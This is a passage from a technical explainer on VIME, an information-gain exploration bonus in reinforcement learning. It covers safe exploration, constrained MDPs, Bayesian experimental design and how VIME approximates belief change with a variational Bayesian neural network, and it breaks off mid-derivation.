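# Information Gain and Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning: VIME and Its Limits

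## Exploration, safety and uncertainty in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. At first it does not know what its actions do, so it has to try some whose results it cannot predict, which is called exploration. Some untried actions cause damage, and research on safe exploration looks for ways to learn without it. An agent that can estimate how little it knows about part of its environment can use that estimate either to explore that part or to avoid it. *VIME* (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration), by Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) at UC Berkeley, Ghent University and OpenAI, presents a method that uses uncertainty to guide exploration.

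### A robot, a room and a staircase

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a room to reach a door on the far side. A staircase leads down from one edge of the room. The robot has no map and does not know the staircase is there.

At each moment the robot is in a state, which here means its position, heading and speed. It picks an action, which here means a speed for each wheel, and ends up in a new state. It receives a reward of 1 if it has reached the door and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and the rule may include chance.

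A Markov decision process puts these pieces together: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r$, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the next state depends on nothing earlier. How the robot came to be at a spot makes no difference to what happens when it turns its wheels there. The agent's goal, as Murphy (2024) sets it out in *Reinforcement Learning*, is the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected total reward:

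$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. The robot does not know the transition probabilities. If it did, it could in principle calculate a good route without moving. Some agents learn a policy from rewards alone, while others, including those that use VIME, also fit a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.

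### Why random actions find so little

An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one. The usual fix is to add randomness. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and its best-rated action otherwise. For continuous controls such as wheel speeds, programmers often add random noise to the chosen value.

This works poorly when rewards are sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. Until our robot first reaches the door, every action it has tried has produced no reward, so it has no reason to prefer any of them and can only cross the room through random noise. The distance a random walk covers grows only as the square root of the number of steps, so reaching a door 100 step-lengths away takes something like 10,000 steps, even on open floor.

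Exploration is much harder when one wrong move undoes the progress so far. *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests this with a chain of states whose only reward is at the far end. Random exploration needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to find the reward in a chain of length $N$, or about a million for a length of 20. The paper reports that within 5,000 episodes, a purely random policy solved a chain of length 11, while ε-greedy, which explores in the same random way but less often, managed only length 8.

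Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, argue that random exploration is wasteful because it ignores what the agent already knows. A robot exploring this way is as likely as ever to drive into a wall it has already hit a thousand times. They advocate "deep exploration", in which the agent takes a series of steps that bring neither reward nor information in order to reach something worth learning.

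One way to take past experience into account is to count visits to each state and give the agent a bonus that shrinks as the count grows, typically $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$ for a state $s$ visited $n(s)$ times. This is easy when the room is divided into a few hundred tiles. But Houthooft and colleagues calculated that for Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker with 20 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions, dividing each dimension into just 10 bins would give a table with $10^{26}$ entries. Filling it at a thousand new entries a second would take more than 200,000 times the age of the universe.

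Counting visits to exact states instead of bins does not help. Radji and Maillard (2026) point out in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* that in a continuous space the probability of visiting exactly the same state twice can be zero, so the counts carry no information. The agent needs a measure of unfamiliarity that generalizes from the states it has visited to similar states it has not. A dynamics model that accurately represents its own uncertainty would provide one.

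### Exploring well is not exploring safely

An agent explores well if it learns a lot from few steps. This standard does not discourage a robot from going onto a staircase, where it could fall. The robot may even learn the most there, because it moves on stairs in ways it never does on a flat floor.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed safe exploration as one of five AI safety problems related to accidents, and called it arguably the most studied of the five. In their example, an office-cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, credits the problem to Pecka and Svoboda (2014) and describes it in terms of constraints that the agent should respect during initial learning as well as in normal operation.

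Amodei and colleagues want to avoid harm that outweighs the long-term value of exploring. Their definition allows some harm if the agent learns enough from it, but a constraint rules out that trade-off. Most methods intended to guarantee safety use a constraint, so safe exploration here means keeping harm within a set limit both during and after learning.

Safe exploration is difficult mainly because the agent must stay safe during learning. An ordinary agent can fall down stairs while learning to avoid them and still end up with a faultless policy. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) criticize most existing guarantees for holding only once the policy has settled, or only on average. Their example is a rover on Mars sampling terrain of unknown safety, where even a single mistake may be unacceptable.

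Better exploration can also make the danger worse. Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent that follows one coherent exploratory plan over a long period could do more harm than one acting at random. In our room, the robot with noisy wheels jitters around its starting point and probably never gets near the staircase, while the robot that seeks out unfamiliar places drives straight to it.

Engineers often write a rule to prevent a specific disaster. *Concrete Problems* gives the example of a learning helicopter with a hard-coded routine that overrides its policy and gains height whenever it gets too close to the ground. This is sensible when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. Safe exploration is harder when nobody has told the agent what to avoid.

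### Putting the limit into the mathematics

The usual formal tool is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost $c(s,a)$ to the reward and sets a safety budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

where $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run under policy $\pi$. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, illustrate it with robot navigation, charging a cost of 1 for each collision. If our robot pays 1 for each fall and $d$ is 0.01, an acceptable policy falls at most once in a hundred runs on average.

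Subtracting a penalty from the reward can still leave the agent better off taking an unsafe action. Suppose a fall loses 5 points, and a shortcut along the edge of the stairs earns 1 extra point but ends in a fall one time in ten. The average penalty is half a point, so the agent still gains by taking the shortcut. The constrained version rejects it, because 0.1 falls per run is ten times the budget. A designer could raise the penalty, but how high it has to go depends on how much reward is available elsewhere, which the agent has yet to find out. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also argues for keeping the safety constraint separate from the reward, so that an agent cannot offset harmful behaviour with high performance.

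If the budget $d$ applied only to the final policy, the robot could fall any number of times while learning. Wendl and colleagues therefore require every policy the agent uses, from the first episode to the last, to stay within $d$, though it may perform poorly at the task. This limits only the expected cost, so a budget of 0.01 falls per run still allows, on average, a hundred falls in ten thousand practice runs. Murali and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring that with high probability the agent never enters an unsafe state. Which standard is appropriate depends on how badly a fall would damage the robot.

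An agent that starts with no knowledge cannot meet either standard, because its first move could be fatal. As and colleagues assume that the agent begins with at least one policy known to be safe, and Murali and colleagues assume a set of safe starting states. For our robot, the safe starting states might be a patch of floor that its owner has checked. The robot must judge everything beyond that patch from what it has learned so far, so it needs a way to measure how much it has learned.

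### Measuring what the robot does not know

Suppose the robot comes to a dark patch that is either carpet or the top of the stairs. Before testing the patch, it gives each possibility a probability of one half, which is its prior. It then moves forward a centimetre and tilts. Say a tilt happens 90% of the time at the edge of a stair and 20% of the time on carpet, because carpet can be rucked. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of a tilt under that explanation, giving 0.45 and 0.10, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The new probabilities, 0.82 for stairs and 0.18 for carpet, are the posterior. A real dynamics model has thousands of adjustable parameters, and its posterior is a probability distribution over their possible values.

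Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. For probabilities $p_i$, it equals $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits. The even prior has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two possibilities, and the posterior has an entropy of 0.68 bits.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two beliefs:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

With the posterior as $p$ and the prior as $q$, the KL divergence is 0.32 bits. It is never negative, and it is zero if an observation changes nothing. The order matters, since swapping the two beliefs gives 0.37 bits. The divergence from the prior to the posterior is the information gain of the observation, and VIME rewards its agent for it.

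Not all uncertainty is worth trying to reduce. If the robot's wheels slip by a random amount on polished wood, it cannot predict exactly where it will stop, however often it has driven there. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. Not knowing whether the dark patch is a staircase is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that the right observation would remove. The line between the two depends on the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write in their survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), that a change of context can turn one kind into the other. For example, if the robot had a sensor for floor polish, it could learn to predict some of the slipping that looked random.

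Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that the common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data will reduce, is wrong unless it specifies where the data come from. In the counterexample, all the training data come from one place, where the outcomes are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit decides the outcome at a second place. A single observation at the second place reveals the bit, but no amount of data from the first does. Similarly, our robot could spend a year at the door end of the room and learn nothing about the dark patch. This is a problem for safety because the one observation that would resolve the uncertainty may be the one the robot must not make.

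### One estimate, two jobs

VIME uses uncertainty only to attract. Its agent maximises a modified reward,

$$r' = r + \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

in which the KL divergence is the information gain from the latest transition and the constant $\eta$ sets how strongly the agent favours exploring. There is no cost term and no budget. The robot's first trip down the stairs would probably earn it one of the largest bonuses of its life. A designer could write a penalty for falling into $r$, but the agent would then weigh the penalty against the bonus, with no limit on the outcome.

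The use of uncertainty to limit exploration came from a separate line of work. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, searches for the best setting of an unknown system while testing only settings that its statistical model rates as safe with high probability. It can move directly from any safe setting to any other, but a robot, as Murali and colleagues note, needs a safe path to each place and another one out. Turchetta and colleagues extended the approach to Markov decision processes with finitely many states in 2016, and Berkenkamp and colleagues extended it to continuous ones in 2017. The two lines of work differed more in their methods than in their people. John Schulman co-wrote both *VIME* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared in the same year.

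Later work combines information-seeking exploration with safety constraints. ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, learns a dynamics model and uses its epistemic uncertainty in two ways. The agent seeks out behaviour whose results are most uncertain under the model, and it chooses only among policies that would stay within the safety budget even if the worst plausible version of the model were true.

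Directing exploration and limiting it place different demands on the uncertainty estimate. To direct exploration, the estimate only needs to score unfamiliar places higher than familiar ones. VIME rescales its information gains by their recent typical size, so only relative differences count. A safety limit depends on the estimate's actual value. If the estimate is half the true uncertainty everywhere, the robot still explores places in the same order, but its safety margin at the edge of the stairs is half what it should be. If the estimate is too high, the robot never leaves the patch of floor it has already checked. It is therefore unclear whether a single estimate can serve both purposes, since the safety limit matters most where the agent has the least data.

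## Information gain as a reward for exploring

VIME's reward goes back to a question in statistics about which experiment to run. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) considered a scientist who wants to learn about the world and has no particular decision to make. The scientist starts with a prior over some unknown quantity. Lindley scored an experiment by how much its result should reduce, on average, the entropy of the scientist's belief about that quantity. An experiment scores zero if the scientist can already predict its result.

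Lindley proposed this score without deriving it from decision theory. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) credits Bernardo with that derivation in 1979. Suppose a scientist's only decision is which probability distribution to publish, and the utility is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the truth. The scientist then does best by publishing their actual posterior, and the expected gain in utility from running an experiment equals Lindley's score. Statisticians still use the score widely, according to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026).

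### Machines that look for something to learn

In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning agent whenever its model of the world made a bad prediction. The agent would go where the model was wrong, the model would improve, and the agent would move on as the reward shrank. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, pointed out a flaw. If part of the environment is random, the model keeps making errors there and the agent keeps earning reward.

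The 1991 system instead rewards improvement in the model's predictions. A second module learns how reliable those predictions are in each situation, and the agent earns reward in proportion to the change in reliability. Schmidhuber tested the system in a two-dimensional world of 100 states, where some reactions were random. The model's error on the non-random reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search. In a later essay, Schmidhuber compares this behaviour to that of an infant, who gets bored by things it understands well and by things it does not understand at all.

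Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, brought in information theory. Their agent counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state, and uses the counts to estimate the transition probabilities. Its reward after every step is the size of the change in these estimates. To measure that change, they tried the sum of absolute differences and the change in entropy, and also proposed the KL divergence. This KL divergence compares the old and new predictions of the next state, whereas Lindley's score concerns beliefs about the parameters, which also include how sure the agent is of its estimates.

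Their larger test had 100 states and 100 actions. In 99 of the states, each action always had the same result. In the last one, every action sent the agent to a random state, so nearly everything worth learning was there. Random search took 1.6 billion steps to learn a model with 459.0 of the environment's 460.5 nats of entropy (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the curious agent took 26 million. In a smaller test with 10 states, though, the curious agent did worse at first. After 1,024 steps, its model was still more than 20 times as far from the truth as random search's, and it took the lead only at about 16,000 steps. They also note that one can always design an environment where curiosity may "kill the cat", or at least get in the way of the task.

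Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, returned to beliefs about parameters and worked out how an agent should act to gain as much information as possible over its lifetime. VIME builds on their formulation.

### Deriving the reward

Let $p(\theta)$ be the agent's current belief about the parameters $\theta$ of its dynamics model. The agent is considering an action. With parameters $\theta$, the model gives the next state $s'$ a probability $p(s'|\theta)$. Averaging over the belief gives the agent's own prediction:

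$$p(s')=\int p(s'|\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

All of these also depend on the action and the data so far, but the formulas omit this for readability. After observing $s'$, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule to $p(\theta|s')=p(\theta)\,p(s'|\theta)/p(s')$.

Lindley's score is the expected fall in entropy:

$$H[p(\theta)]-\mathbb{E}_{s'}H[p(\theta|s')]=-\int p(\theta)\ln p(\theta)\,d\theta+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\int p(\theta|s')\ln p(\theta|s')\,d\theta$$

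The next step uses the fact that the possible new beliefs average out to the current one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,p(\theta|s')=\int p(\theta)\,p(s'|\theta)\,ds'=p(\theta)$$

An agent that expected new data to shift its belief in a particular direction should have shifted it already. This allows us to replace the $p(\theta)$ in front of the first logarithm with $\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,p(\theta|s')$ and combine the two terms:

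$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\int p(\theta|s')\ln\frac{p(\theta|s')}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(\theta|s')\,\|\,p(\theta)\big]$$

So the expected fall in entropy equals the expected KL divergence from the old belief to the new one. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $p(s')$ gives a third form:

$$\iint p(s',\theta)\ln\frac{p(s',\theta)}{p(s')\,p(\theta)}\,d\theta\,ds'=I(S';\Theta)$$

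This is the mutual information between the next state and the parameters, which is zero if they are independent. It is symmetric, so it is also the amount that knowing the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the next state:

$$I(S';\Theta)=H[p(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}H[p(s'|\theta)]$$

The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what will happen. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the parameters, which is the aleatoric part. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the epistemic part.

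### The agent's predictions or the real world

The averaging step is valid only if the outcomes follow the agent's own prediction $p(s')$. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues define expected information gain using this prediction in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023). Houthooft and colleagues instead write the average over the environment's true dynamics, for which the identity does not hold in general.

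In the earlier example of the robot and the dark patch, a tilt is 90% likely at the edge of a stair and 20% likely on carpet. Suppose the robot now starts out 90% sure that the patch is carpet. If it tilts, the probability of stairs rises from 0.10 to 0.33. The robot becomes less certain, so its entropy rises by 0.45 bits, but the KL divergence is still positive, at 0.29 bits. If it stays level, its entropy falls by 0.36 bits and the KL divergence is 0.09 bits. The robot gives a tilt a probability of 0.27. Weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes, the fall in entropy and the KL divergence both average 0.145 bits.

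But suppose the patch really is a staircase, so that the robot tilts 90% of the time. Its entropy then rises by 0.37 bits on average. The average reduction in entropy is therefore negative and no longer matches the average KL divergence, which is positive at 0.27 bits.

VIME rewards the agent with the KL divergence for each transition it observes, instead of computing the average. Over many trials, the bonus therefore averages out under the true dynamics. It measures how far the agent's belief moved, whether or not the agent became more certain. Here the mistaken robot would earn a bonus nearly twice the information gain it expected. An agent choosing informative actions in advance can rely only on its own predictions. Rainforth and colleagues accept that this makes the method depend on the quality of the model, and call the dependence arguably unavoidable, since the data do not exist yet.

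### A lever with unknown odds

A lever either pays out or does not, and the agent does not know the probability $p$ that it pays. It starts with a uniform prior, treating every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the first pull pays out, Bayes' rule turns the flat density into $2p$, and the information gain is

$$\int_0^1 2p\,\ln(2p)\,dp=\ln 2-\tfrac12\approx 0.193\text{ nats}$$

A failure gives the same figure by symmetry, so 0.193 nats is also the expected gain.

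The beta distribution describes the agent's belief after any number of pulls. Starting from the uniform prior, which is Beta(1,1), each success adds 1 to the first number and each failure adds 1 to the second. If the agent has seen equally many of each and holds the belief Beta(m,m), a formula that Sun and colleagues give for this family of beliefs reduces to

$$\text{expected gain}=\ln 2-\sum_{k=m+1}^{2m}\frac1k$$

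The table splits the agent's uncertainty about the next pull into its two parts, in nats.

| Belief | Pulls so far | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric part | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Beta(10,10) | 18 | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.024 |
| Beta(50,50) | 98 | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |

The total is the same in every row because the agent always predicts a payout with probability one half. Its Shannon surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the outcome, is also 0.693 nats every time. An agent rewarded for surprise or prediction error would therefore earn as much reward from the hundredth pull as from the first, which is why such agents can become stuck on noise. Information gain falls by a factor of almost 40 by the hundredth pull.

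The word "surprise" can be confusing here. Houthooft and colleagues use it to mean the change in the agent's belief, which others call Bayesian surprise. This kind of surprise fades as the agent learns.

Sun and colleagues proved that the expected gain falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations plus a constant from the prior. The usual count-based bonus falls more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The total gain still has no upper limit, because the sum of $1/n$ grows logarithmically. An agent that runs forever without discounting could therefore keep collecting information from one lever, in ever smaller amounts.

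### Adding information to the task reward

In terms of the agent's beliefs, VIME's combined reward for the step after time $t$ is

$$r'_t=r_t+\eta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(\theta|\xi_{t+1})\,\|\,p(\theta|\xi_t)\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward for that step and $\xi_t$ is everything the agent has seen up to time $t$. The constant $\eta$ works as an exchange rate: it sets how many points of task reward one nat of information is worth.

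Suppose the agent can pull either the unknown lever or a second lever that it knows pays 1 point 60% of the time. Looking only one pull ahead, it values the second lever at 0.6 and the unknown lever at $0.5+0.193\eta$, so it tries the unknown lever if $\eta$ is above about 0.52. After 98 evenly split pulls, the unknown lever is worth only $0.5+0.005\eta$, and the agent keeps pulling it only if $\eta$ exceeds 20. If $\eta$ is between these two thresholds, the agent investigates for a while and then settles for the better lever.

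Houthooft and colleagues varied $\eta$ on MountainCar, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to escape from a valley. The agent explored at the expense of the task when $\eta$ was too high, and did no better than random noise when it was too low. A wide range of values in between worked well with all three learning algorithms they tried.

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that the combined reward can also be derived from a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises its task reward while collecting at least a set amount of intrinsic reward. The safety problem has the same form, except that it sets a maximum on harm instead of a minimum on exploration. They also prove that information-gain bonuses converge to zero as the agent becomes certain of the dynamics. A bonus that persisted could permanently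 draw the agent away from the best policy for its task.

### Planning over future beliefs

The agent would not need a hand-chosen $\eta$ if it could plan for what it will learn. In the lever example, its belief is two counts. A pull from Beta(1,1) leads to Beta(2,1) or Beta(1,2) with equal probability, and the agent can calculate the odds of every later change in the same way. If it includes the counts in its state, the unknown lever becomes a Markov decision process with no unknowns. A process whose states combine the agent's physical situation with its belief is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its optimal policy explores exactly as much as later rewards justify, without a bonus.

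Hennig (2011), in *Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Gaussian Systems*, calls the optimal Bayesian solution to a reinforcement learning problem intractable in general. Hennig assumed that all of the agent's beliefs were Gaussian processes, a mathematically convenient kind of distribution over functions, and even then a first-order approximation led to a partial differential equation in infinitely many dimensions.

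Sun and colleagues set the task aside and considered an agent that only wants information. With $\tau$ steps left and a history $h$, the value of an action $a$ is

$$q_\tau(h,a)=g(h,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}q_{\tau-1}(h',a')\Big]$$

where $g$ is the expected information gain of the next step and $h'$ is the history after it. The agent may accept a dull step if it leads somewhere informative. Computing this exactly means following every combination of actions and outcomes. With 10 actions and 10 possible next states, looking five steps ahead already takes ten billion branches.

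The shortcut is to hold the belief fixed while planning, which leaves an ordinary decision problem. The agent solves that problem, takes one step, updates its belief, and plans again. The error shrinks with the square of the number of times the agent has tried its least-tried action. In an environment where the agent can get from any state to any other, the relative error goes to zero.

Early on, though, the error can be large. An agent that holds its belief fixed values ten pulls of a new lever at ten times 0.193, or 1.93 nats (ignoring discounting). The real expected gain is 0.85 nats, because each pull leaves less to learn from the next. VIME has a similar problem because it updates its model only between batches of experience and measures every transition in a batch against the same belief. A robot that repeats a new manoeuvre ten times in one batch can therefore receive nearly the first-time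 bonus each time.

VIME is also further from the ideal than the shortcut of Sun and colleagues, because it does not plan with its model. It passes the combined rewards to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts the policy towards actions that have earned high rewards. The information rewards reflect what was informative when the agent acted, and the agent may already know it by the time the policy has changed.

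Information gains add up only in expectation. Suppose the first pull of the lever succeeds and the second fails. The two gains are 0.193 and 0.265 nats, 0.458 in total. But the final belief, Beta(2,2), is only 0.125 nats from the uniform prior, closer than it was after one pull, because the failure partly offset the success. Ordinary rewards differ because later outcomes don't reduce what the agent has already earned. Sun and colleagues conclude that an agent can treat information gains as additive rewards only when it is planning ahead, before it knows the outcomes.

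Even so, other measures of belief change behave worse. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, compare an action that reveals four random bits at once with one that reveals only three of them, one at a time. Information gain is correctly higher for the first, at 4 bits to 3. If the reward is instead the total absolute change in the probabilities, the three small updates give a total of 3 and the single large one gives only 1.875, so the agent prefers the action that reveals less. Viteri and colleagues show that information gain avoids this problem because its expected sum depends only on the agent's uncertainty at the beginning and end.

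Sun and colleagues tested how much planning matters in a world of 60 states, with two clusters of five states joined by a corridor of 50. Moves had random outcomes in the clusters but predictable ones in the corridor. One agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action from past rewards, with the one-step information gain as its reward. It never left the first cluster. After a few attempts it had nothing more to learn from the corridor, so it soon estimated that entering it was worthless, even though the second cluster was still unexplored. The agent that planned with its belief held fixed travelled back and forth between the clusters and learned fastest, especially early on. These results come from one typical run in a tiny world, but they show that a good exploration reward can fail when the algorithm maximising it does not plan far enough ahead.

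### Compression progress

Schmidhuber later described curiosity in terms of data compression. An agent with a good model can store its history in less space, because it does not need to record what the model can predict. When the model improves, the same history takes up less space, and the saving is the agent's reward. Random noise gives no reward, because no model can compress it.

Houthooft and colleagues connect this to information gain. If $q$ is the agent's approximate belief about the parameters, the length of its history $\xi_t$ in nats is

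$$C(\xi_t;q)=-\ln p(\xi_t)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q\,\|\,p(\theta|\xi_t)\big]$$

The second term is the extra length due to $q$ differing from the true posterior. When the agent updates its belief from $q_{t-1}$ to $q_t$, the first term cancels and the saving is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q_{t-1}\,\|\,p(\theta|\xi_t)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q_t\,\|\,p(\theta|\xi_t)\big]$$

Now assume that the approximation is perfect, so that $q_{t-1}$ and $q_t$ are the true posteriors before and after the latest observation. The second term vanishes, leaving

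$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(\theta|\xi_{t-1})\,\|\,p(\theta|\xi_t)\big]$$

This is information gain with the two beliefs swapped. The swap makes a clear difference for the first pull of the lever, 0.307 nats against 0.193. At Beta(50,50) the figures are 0.00502 and 0.00498, because the two directions give nearly the same value when the belief changes only slightly. Houthooft and colleagues found no significant difference between the two directions in their experiments and give the same explanation. The assumption of a perfect approximation is harder to satisfy because the exact posterior of a neural network generally cannot be computed, so the connection to compression is only approximate for VIME.

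## How VIME computes information gain with a Bayesian neural network

Two counts were enough to describe the agent's belief about the lever, but the dynamics of a walking robot need a richer model, so VIME uses a neural network. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the network's weights, and a network that has such a distribution instead of single values is called a Bayesian neural network. To compute its reward, VIME must estimate how much this distribution changes after each step the agent takes.

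### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

For the simulated walker Walker2D, the network takes in the 26 numbers that describe the state and action, passes them through two hidden layers of 64 units each, and predicts the next state. With 20 outputs, that makes 7,188 adjustable parameters, counting the constant that each unit adds to its inputs. For a data set $\mathcal{D}$ of transitions, the posterior over these parameters is $p(\mathcal{D}|\theta)\,p(\theta)/p(\mathcal{D})$, where

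$$p(\mathcal{D})=\int p(\mathcal{D}|\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The numerator is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights by running the network and reading off the probability it gives to what happened. The denominator adds this up over every possible setting. For the lever, the integral had a simple formula, but a neural network passes its inputs through many nonlinear units, so its integral has no such formula. Trying every setting is also infeasible, because even the small network for MountainCar has about 259 parameters, and just 10 values for each would give $10^{259}$ settings. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, call exact inference intractable for the same two reasons, the number of parameters and the form of the function.

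Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling, can approach the exact posterior if they run for long enough. VIME needs a much faster method because it needs a new posterior for every transition, and on most tasks it collects 5,000 transitions before each policy update.

### Fitting a simpler distribution

Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimisation problem. It starts from a family of simple distributions $q(\theta;\phi)$ and adjusts the parameters $\phi$ until $q$ is as close as possible to the true posterior, as measured by the KL divergence. Hinton and Van Camp proposed this for neural networks in 1993.

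The posterior in that KL divergence is unknown, but Bayes' rule allows us to expand it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q\,\|\,p(\theta|\mathcal{D})\big]=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln q(\theta;\phi)-\ln p(\theta)-\ln p(\mathcal{D}|\theta)\big]+\ln p(\mathcal{D})$$

The troublesome $p(\mathcal{D})$ is now a separate constant that does not depend on $\phi$. Rearranging gives

$$\ln p(\mathcal{D})=L+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q\,\|\,p(\theta|\mathcal{D})\big],\qquad L=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(\mathcal{D}|\theta)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big]$$

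A KL divergence is never negative, so $L$ can never exceed $\ln p(\mathcal{D})$, which is why it is called the variational lower bound. The two terms on the right of the first equation have a fixed sum, so raising $L$ by one nat lowers the KL divergence between $q$ and the posterior by one nat, as Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) also point out in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*. The first term of $L$ rewards weights that predict the data well, and the second penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior.

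Because $\ln p(\mathcal{D})$ is unknown, the value of the bound $L$ does not show how far $q$ is from the true posterior. Even if training finds the best $q$ in the family, that $q$ can be far from the posterior.

VIME's family treats every weight as an independent Gaussian:

$$q(\theta;\phi)=\prod_i \mathcal{N}(\theta_i\,|\,\mu_i,\sigma_i^2)$$

Each weight has a mean $\mu_i$, its most likely value, and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how unsure the agent is about it. To keep $\sigma_i$ positive, the program adjusts a number $\rho_i$ and sets $\sigma_i=\ln(1+e^{\rho_i})$. The Walker2D model then needs 14,376 numbers instead of 7,188. Recording the correlation between every pair of weights would take about 26 million more. Without these correlations, $q$ cannot represent weights that compensate for one another, and it tends to be too narrow when they do.

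VIME trains the network with a method that Blundell and colleagues call Bayes by Backprop. For each weight, it draws a random number $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and sets $\theta=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$. It runs the network with these weights, scores the prediction, and works backwards to find how a small change in each $\mu$ and $\rho$ would change the score. This is possible because all the randomness is in $\varepsilon$, which does not depend on $\mu$ or $\rho$.

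VIME also uses a refinement from Kingma and colleagues. A unit's total input is a sum of independent Gaussian weights multiplied by known inputs $a_i$, so it is itself Gaussian, with mean $\sum_i a_i\mu_i$ and variance $\sum_i a_i^2\sigma_i^2$. The program can therefore draw the total directly instead of drawing each weight. For the middle layer of the Walker2D network, this takes 64 random numbers per example instead of 4,096. If a whole batch shares one draw of the weights, its examples also share the sampling error, which a larger batch does not average out. Drawing the totals separately for each example removes this shared error and makes the gradients less noisy.

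### The algorithm in order

VIME works in rounds called epochs. Houthooft and colleagues set out each one roughly as follows.

1. The policy picks an action, and the environment returns the next state and the task reward.
2. The agent adds the transition (state, action and next state) to a replay pool, a store of recent experience that discards its oldest entries when it is full.
3. VIME estimates how far this one transition would move the agent's belief.
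4. It divides the result by a typical value from recent trajectories.
5. It multiplies the normalised figure by $\eta$ and adds it to the task reward.
6. When the epoch's steps are complete, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy using the combined rewards.
7. The program retrains the dynamics model on random samples from the replay pool.

The published listing puts the retraining before the policy update, but the order makes no difference within an epoch because the program has already computed the rewards.

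Step 3 is the heart of the method. If $\phi_0$ describes the current belief, the belief after one more transition solves

$$\phi'=\arg\min_\phi\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\theta;\phi)\,\|\,q(\theta;\phi_0)\big]-\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(s'|s,a;\theta)\big]\Big]$$

This is the negative of the lower bound, with the current belief as the prior and a single transition as the data. The raw bonus is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(\theta;\phi')\,\|\,q(\theta;\phi_0)]$.

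VIME uses $\phi'$ only to compute the bonus and then discards it. The model changes only in step 7, which fits $q$ to data from the pool, using the original prior $p(\theta)$ in the KL term. Since the bonus calculations in an epoch all start from the same $\phi_0$, they can run in parallel.

### Deriving the fast estimate

Solving the minimisation separately for each of 5,000 transitions would be slow. Houthooft and colleagues allow this but also give a shortcut that takes a single step towards the solution and estimates the KL divergence from that step. A NeurIPS reviewer asked them to state clearly which of the two they recommended, but the published algorithm still lists both.

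The shortcut needs the slope and the curvature of the bracketed expression at $\phi_0$. The KL term is zero there, which is its lowest possible value, so its slope is also zero. The whole gradient $g$ therefore comes from the new transition:

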